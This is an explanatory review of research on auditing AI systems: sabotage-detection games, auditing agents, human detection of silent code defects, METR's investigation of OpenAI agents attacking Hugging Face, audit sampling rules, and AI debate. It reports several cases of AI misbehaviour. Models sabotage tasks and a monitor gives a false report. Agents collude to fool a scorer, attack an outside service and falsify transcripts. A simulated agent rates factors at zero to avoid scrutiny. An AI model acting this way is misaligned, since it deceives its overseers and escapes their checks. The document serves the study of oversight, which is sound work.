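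The harmless models misbehaved in scattered ways, and more often than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. One of them gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The researchers had not planted a hidden plan behind these lapses, though an auditor who had just played the 2025 game might have suspected one. Bowman remained somewhat suspicious of both models, but he could not find further examples of clear sabotage. Scattered faults had a single cause in one game and no planted common cause in the other, so an auditor can't tell from their number and variety alone whether they share a cause.

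Without Bowman, the agent would have reported only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall summaries for the other two models did not. Those models' average scores also looked no worse than those of the harmless models. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 instead of 2, for example, the average rises by only 0.04. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

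Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent could have caught all three saboteurs on its own if the harmless models had behaved as well as released Claude models. They expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect. Auditors might then have to compare models' average performance, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do effectively. The game tested whether an auditor could detect sabotage, but not whether he could explain it.

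### Testing human auditors and auditing agents

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. To test them again, researchers have to plant a new flaw, which may be easier or harder to find. Expert auditors are scarce and differ in skill, so researchers struggle to recruit enough of them to separate the effect of a tool or a bias from luck.

Auditing agents remove some of these obstacles. Researchers can start many copies of an agent from the same state, change one thing for half of them and compare the results. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with planted behaviours, and used an agent to compare auditing tools on them.

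Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran an experiment of this kind using Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a situation, a target model responds to it, and a judge model scores the response from 1 to 10. The researchers replaced the single judge with a panel of three. They looked for three behaviours in coding agents: obeying harmful instructions, supporting a bad change to the code when a user insisted, and using unintended workarounds when a task was impossible (reward hacking). They tested four pairings of auditor and target, usually with 20 audits per pairing and condition.

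The material given to the auditor model affected how much reward hacking it found. When it received the code of a real software project as inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings already scored close to the minimum without the code. When the auditor instead received records of the target's behaviour on a related test, scores rose in all four pairings, in one from 1.7 to 6.1.

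The records came with a short summary of the research behind the test, and in a follow-up experiment the summary without the records produced most of the rise. Slater and colleagues suggest that the auditor learned more from the summary about what to look for and how to provoke it. The rise did not appear when they described reward hacking differently, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours.

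A low score from an automated audit is weak evidence that a model is safe, because an auditor model with different reading material might have provoked reward hacking. A high score is also hard to interpret as a rate of reward hacking, because it may show only that the auditor was good at creating situations that provoke it.

Researchers could use auditing agents to run the refund chatbot experiment hundreds of times with one or two planted causes. This would show whether the agents prefer simpler explanations, but people might not share that preference. Auditing agents can fixate on an early hypothesis, as human auditors might, but they also fail in ways that people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation. Twenty copies of one agent probably share leanings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between twenty people with different backgrounds.

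### Checks that could not have exposed the fault

An overseer has to notice that something is wrong before choosing between explanations. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice defects in an AI agent's code. Each of 36 people who could program in Python completed six programming tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code.

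One task was to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects and traced how far participants got in each:

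| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, making 28 in total. In most of the other 43 tasks, they checked the code but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. In five, they had the evidence but misread it. They were still confident, rating their solution 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks.

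Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Repairing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that more time would have helped. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 per cent in the second half of the session, after they had seen their earlier results. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they recognised defects more often. Practice, the feedback or both could explain this improvement.

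A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task immediately before had an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat the difference as suggestive.

The tasks were short, and the share of defects resolved varied from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, so the overall success rate doesn't generalise to other work. But professionals describe similar habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents at work and found that some treat test results as guarantees of correct code. All 17 were experienced with agents, and 12 worked at the same company.

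These studies support one part of the argument about audits, which is that people can feel they have investigated enough when their checks could not have revealed the problem. An overseer who tests explanation A only on angry customers is in a similar position. The studies did not involve explanations with different numbers of causes, and they don't show that people stop early because they like simplicity. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said that the stakes were low or that they had trusted the tests.

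### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In real incidents nobody has planted the cause, so investigators have no known answer to check their explanations against. After a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They describe their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

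OpenAI had given the agents security tasks, with an automated scorer to judge the results. The agents might have attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, or to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer, on several grounds:

- The agents had already found a way to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate with each other, so they had little need to steal them.
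- They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. A stolen answer would not have solved that problem.
- Many were confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little to gain from looking for a legitimate solution.
- The attack grew out of projects that the agents had already started in order to fool the scorer, and they hoped that records of other runs would contain clues.

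This evidence helps distinguish the two motives. Either could explain an attack on Hugging Face, but an agent that already has the answers is much less likely to attack in order to steal them. The roughly 700 agents involved read the same message board and passed ideas to each other, so their stated reasons provide weaker support than 700 independent accounts would.

The group's motive also doesn't fully explain why individual agents joined. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought helping the group cheat would be broadly useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The impossible tasks, which OpenAI had assigned by mistake, also mattered, since the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had one.

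"They wanted to understand the scorer" is therefore a good short answer to what the agents were after, but it doesn't cover everything OpenAI would need to fix. If OpenAI removed the impossible tasks, its agents would have less reason to cheat, but they might still help each other do things they knew were wrong. METR gives the main motive first and the others separately, which makes its account easier to test than an unranked list.

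The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts that included the agents' reasoning text. A small part of the activity was missing from the data, and the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the falsification that the investigators saw was small in scale. Reasoning text can also leave out real causes, but here it agrees with what the agents did, which makes it stronger evidence. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

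The investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack, so they could not test whether it would still have attacked if, for example, it had known how the scorer worked. OpenAI and METR had also agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Readers can learn from the report what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, but not which part of their training OpenAI would need to change.

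## What helps overseers choose the correct explanation?

Unlike METR's investigators, an overseer of the refund chatbot can still run the model and decide what to test. Researchers have tested some of the remedies below on people, but mostly on people judging AI advice or scientific claims, so the results may not apply to explanations of AI behaviour. The tests that did involve explanations of AI behaviour used language models or simulated agents instead of human overseers.

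### Comparing explanations on equal terms

The easiest remedies change how the explanations are worded. An overseer can counter the habit of ignoring absent causes by extending explanation A to "it placates angry customers, it reads the dates correctly, and its developers did not reward short conversations". Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2024) reduced the preference for one cause by making absent causes harder to overlook, but their clock puzzles suggest that just naming the absent causes may not be enough. It may help to state what should follow from each absence. For instance, if the chatbot reads dates correctly, making the dates unmistakable should not change the refund rate. The main drawback is that somebody has to think of the absent causes first.

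If the shop has records of similar chatbots, the overseer can also state how common each combination is. Lombrozo found that most people stopped choosing the single disease as the explanation once they could directly compare how often it and the pair of diseases occurred. In the earlier example, 18 in 100 similar chatbots would have B and C without A, and 3 in 100 would have A alone. These two numbers are easier to use than three separate rates that the reader must multiply.

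Writing both explanations in equally plain language is meant to counter people's dislike of explanations that take effort to read. In the preprint on accessible descriptions, it removed the bias towards one cause. The editing takes little time, but a skilful editor can make a weak explanation sound better supported than it is. The same person should therefore edit both, preferably without knowing which one the auditors favour.

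Practice helped in that preprint too, and Dissanayake's programmers caught more silent defects in the second half of their session. Overseers can only learn from practice if somebody tells them the right answers, so an organisation training them would need chatbots whose faults have planted causes. The set should include faults with one cause and faults with two, or overseers may learn to give the same answer every time.

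### Predicting the results, then removing causes together

An overseer who sees the results first can often make them fit the explanation they already believe. If refunds continue after a repair, someone who believes explanation A will say that A predicted this, and someone who believes explanation B will say that the repair was incomplete. Writing down the rival explanations and their predictions beforehand makes this harder. It also exposes tests that would give the same result under every explanation. Nobody seems to have tested this step on its own with people judging explanations of AI, so the case for it rests on Bayes' rule.

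Suppose the chatbot wrongly grants 40 per cent of late requests, and the shop can remove B by making the dates unmistakable and C by training a copy without the reward. The overseer allows 5 per cent for ordinary mistakes and writes down what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Original | Without B | Without C | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the only cause | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
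| B is the only cause | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| B and C each add refunds of their own | 40% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Refunds need both B and C | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Either B or C is enough | 40% | about 40% | about 40% | 5% |

The shop then runs the tests and gets 40, 38, 39 and 5 per cent. If B were the only cause, removing it alone would have produced the full 35-point fall. If B and C each added separate refunds, the falls from removing each one would add up to 35 points (20 + 15 in the table). Instead, the separate falls are only 2 points and 1 point, while removing both causes lowers the rate by 35. Assuming that neither cause ever prevents a refund, either could therefore have produced the refund without the other in at least 32 of every 100 late requests.

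Without the last column, these results would look almost exactly like the first row, and the overseer would probably choose A. The last column is also the easiest to measure, although training the copy takes the most resources. By the formula used earlier for minor causes, the shop needs about 20 conversations in each group to detect a fall from 40 to 5 per cent, but about 9,300 to detect a fall from 40 to 38.

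A small shortfall doesn't show that the causes can usually replace each other, because independent causes sometimes overlap by chance. In the earlier example, B alone produced refunds in 40 per cent of cases, C alone in 30 per cent, and the two together in 58 per cent. Removing B lowers the rate by 28 points and removing C lowers it by 18, which adds up to 46 instead of 58. The missing 12 points are the requests in which both causes happened to be at work (0.4 × 0.3).

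The overseer should also check that the chatbot still grants refunds to customers who ask within thirty days. If the two changes together made it refuse everyone, the fall to 5 per cent is weak evidence about B and C.

With more suspected causes, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Two causes need four versions of the chatbot, five need 32, and ten need 1,024. A plan that needs fewer versions is to test the original, a version with every suspected cause removed, versions with one removed, and versions with only one left in. Ten causes then need 22 versions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, made the same comparisons when they planted five changes in each of 100 software projects. They checked that a test for each change failed when the change was present, alone or with the other four, and passed when it was absent. This plan can miss which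 combinations matter. If any two of five causes are enough to produce the behaviour, it will still appear when one cause is removed but not when only one is left in, so the overseer learns only that some combination matters.

### Judging before seeing the AI's explanation

An overseer who reads the chatbot's reasoning text first may never think of the rival explanation. Designers try to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's output, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted wrong AI advice less often with such designs than with ordinary explanations. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

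Ghosh and colleagues ran a newer test with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and most participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One group looked for assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A control group had no questions. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds may have been no better, or even worse. Yet participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an auditing team that chose its procedures by asking its members would probably choose the less effective questions.

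When these participants answered what-if questions, they only imagined the change, whereas in a counterfactual test someone makes it. Levy's participants could barely predict the effect of deleting a sentence from a reasoning text. It would make sense for overseers to ask questions such as "is this the only cause?" to find hidden assumptions, and to make a change when they want to know its effect.

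*AI Watchdog* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations. The designs failed particularly for people low in need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. But Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people low and high in need for cognition when they judged loan applications with AI help, so this trait may not be a good basis for choosing auditors.

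Hiding part of an explanation, so that people must work out the rest, has also had limited success. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations made people less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions than no explanation did, but full explanations worked better. The full explanations probably made the suggestions easy to check in these tasks. Explanations of neural networks seldom do that, so the result may not apply to them.

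Forcing designs take users more time and can frustrate them. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a warning that users of consumer products typically abandon tools that demand mental effort, though professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate them. Auditors have less choice about their tools than consumers do, so this risk matters less for them.

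A more serious risk is that judging first may make overseers stick with a wrong guess, since committing to an explanation distorted what Pacer and Lombrozo's participants remembered. Overseers can record an independent judgement without committing to one answer by writing down probabilities for the rival explanations, say 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B and C together.

### Checking causes that the model does not mention

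Auditors with little time may test only the causes that a model says were important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analyse what goes wrong. In their setting, a model answers a question and rates the importance of each factor in the input from 0 to 1. An auditor checks a factor by replacing it several times and counting how often the answer changes. The auditor can afford to check only k of the m factors, and it seems sensible to concentrate on those with high ratings. The probability of checking a factor is then:

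k × (its reported importance) / (sum of all reported importances)

Suppose the refund chatbot rates the purchase date at 0.8, the price at 0.2 and the customer's tone at 0, and the auditor can check one of these factors per refund. The ratings add up to 1, so the auditor has an 80 per cent chance of checking the date, a 20 per cent chance of checking the price and no chance of checking the tone. If A is true, the tone is the real cause, and the auditor will never test it.

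Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to reserve a share α of the budget for checks that ignore the ratings. Dividing this share equally gives each factor a minimum probability, or floor:

α × k/m + (1 − α) × k × (its reported importance) / (sum of all reported importances)

With α at 10 per cent, the tone gets 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.033.

| Factor | Reported importance | Checked in proportion | Checked with a 10 per cent floor |
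|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase date | 0.8 | 80% | 75.3% |
| Price | 0.2 | 20% | 21.3% |
| Customer's tone | 0 | 0% | 3.3% |

The total number of checks stays the same. The auditor now tests the tone in about one refund in thirty, which gives a 97 per cent chance of testing it at least once in a hundred refunds. In Zhang and colleagues' example, which has five factors, an unreported factor gets a tenth of the budget. Their formula with an equal floor would give it only a fiftieth, so auditors with long lists of factors may want a larger α.

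The floor also matters if developers reward a model for accurate ratings. Zhang and colleagues deduct points according to the squared gap between a rating and the measured importance. Suppose a factor's true importance is 0.5 and the auditor replaces it three times. Because the measurement varies by chance, an honest rating of 0.5 still loses an average of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083 points per check. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their ratings, a factor rated 0 is never checked, so the model loses nothing. If the auditor checks every factor equally often, a rating of 0 loses an average of 0.5² + 0.083 = 0.333 points per check, which is more than the honest rating loses.

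Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always maximised its score. With proportional checks, the agent rated 36.9 per cent of factors at zero to avoid scrutiny. With a 10 per cent floor, about 98 per cent of its ratings were honest. Giving the agent a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checked caused the opposite problem, because the agent then exaggerated factors that had no influence.

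Five real language models behaved in much the same way when Zhang and colleagues showed them the expected reward for each possible report. They responded much more weakly when given only a description of the rule. Current models may therefore not exploit proportional checks by themselves, but the floor is still useful because models also misreport for other reasons. In one case, a model read that Helen had done badly and John well on the maths questions in a job interview. It answered that John was good at maths and rated gender at 0, although swapping the genders changed its answer.

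The auditor still needs joint removal in addition to the floor, because replacing one factor at a time can't detect combinations of factors, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. No rule for checking the input can find a reward in training, such as C.

### Linking claims to evidence

When an AI agent has worked for hours, an overseer may know what to check but not where to find it in the agent's records. Sun and colleagues built a tool that sorts these records into short sequences of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported, with every item linked to its source. For finished code, the sequences consist of conditions, operations and results instead. The tool sorts by fixed rules, without a language model, so the sorting can't introduce invented evidence. A language model acting as a monitor then reads the sorted records and names decisions that the user should verify.

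One of their tests used 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Eight monitors saw the records up to the objection. Reading the original records, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of sessions, depending on the model. With the tool, they did so in 37 to 61 per cent, and every model improved by 3 to 12 percentage points.

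Finding the evidence did not always help the monitors understand it. In the projects with planted changes, the tool raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, but its score for understanding the change stayed at 0.60. On other measures, a few models did slightly worse with the tool. An overseer could also open the right file and still misread the cause.

Sun and colleagues also added the tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks, along with instructions about what to look for and prompts to start a review. In one task, a new method beat the old one, but the agent had searched longer for good settings with the new method. Codex warned that the method alone might not explain the gain when it had these additions, but did not disclose the problem without them. A preference for simple explanations could lead an overseer to miss this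 kind of second cause. However, the instructions or prompts, rather than the links, may have led to the warning. Five selected cases also can't show how often the approach would work.

None of these experiments measured whether people judged better with linked evidence. *AI Watchdog* cites the most relevant result from research with people. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. Links should lower that effort, but only for claims about what the records contain. A link can show the overseer the line where the chatbot read a date, but checking whether the date caused the refund still requires a counterfactual test.

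### Letting AI systems argue

An overseer who has only one explanation may not notice what it leaves out. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). About half of the judges started with a false belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words.

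People who judged a debate individually chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was true, and their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate group's improvement is statistically reliable, but the group started below 50 per cent, so its members would have improved by abandoning their beliefs and guessing. After the debate, 53 of the 92 people were correct, and people guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven. When Carro and colleagues added judges who saw a debate before discussing it in a group, accuracy after the debate was 61.3 per cent, which is harder to explain by guessing.

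Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Those who were at least 85 per cent confident after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 56 per cent for the rest. But they made up only 28 per cent of the sample, so an overseer who acted only on confident verdicts would have to settle most cases some other way.

Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after. When judges' votes were combined and weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. But combining votes can't correct an error that most judges share, such as the popular wrong answers about reasoning texts.

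*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a clearer advantage for debate over a single adviser when people judged claims about COVID-19. Among judges who began with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4 to 55.9. The chatbot's own account of a refund is rather like the single adviser's advice, because nobody argues the other side.

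Earlier debate experiments had mixed results, according to Carro and colleagues' review. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not read in full. In later work, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer directly. Debate may therefore suit audits in which the debaters can search thousands of transcripts the overseer has no time to read. It would add less if they only reargued evidence the overseer had already seen.

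Using a weaker AI as the judge would save human time, but the results are unreliable. After debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Each debate in Carro and colleagues' experiments had one true side and one false side. A debate between "A" and "B and C" might have no true side, for instance if the chatbot both placates angry customers and misreads dates. The overseer would do better to hold a separate debate on whether each suspected cause is real, and to let the debaters ask for tests that remove several causes at once.
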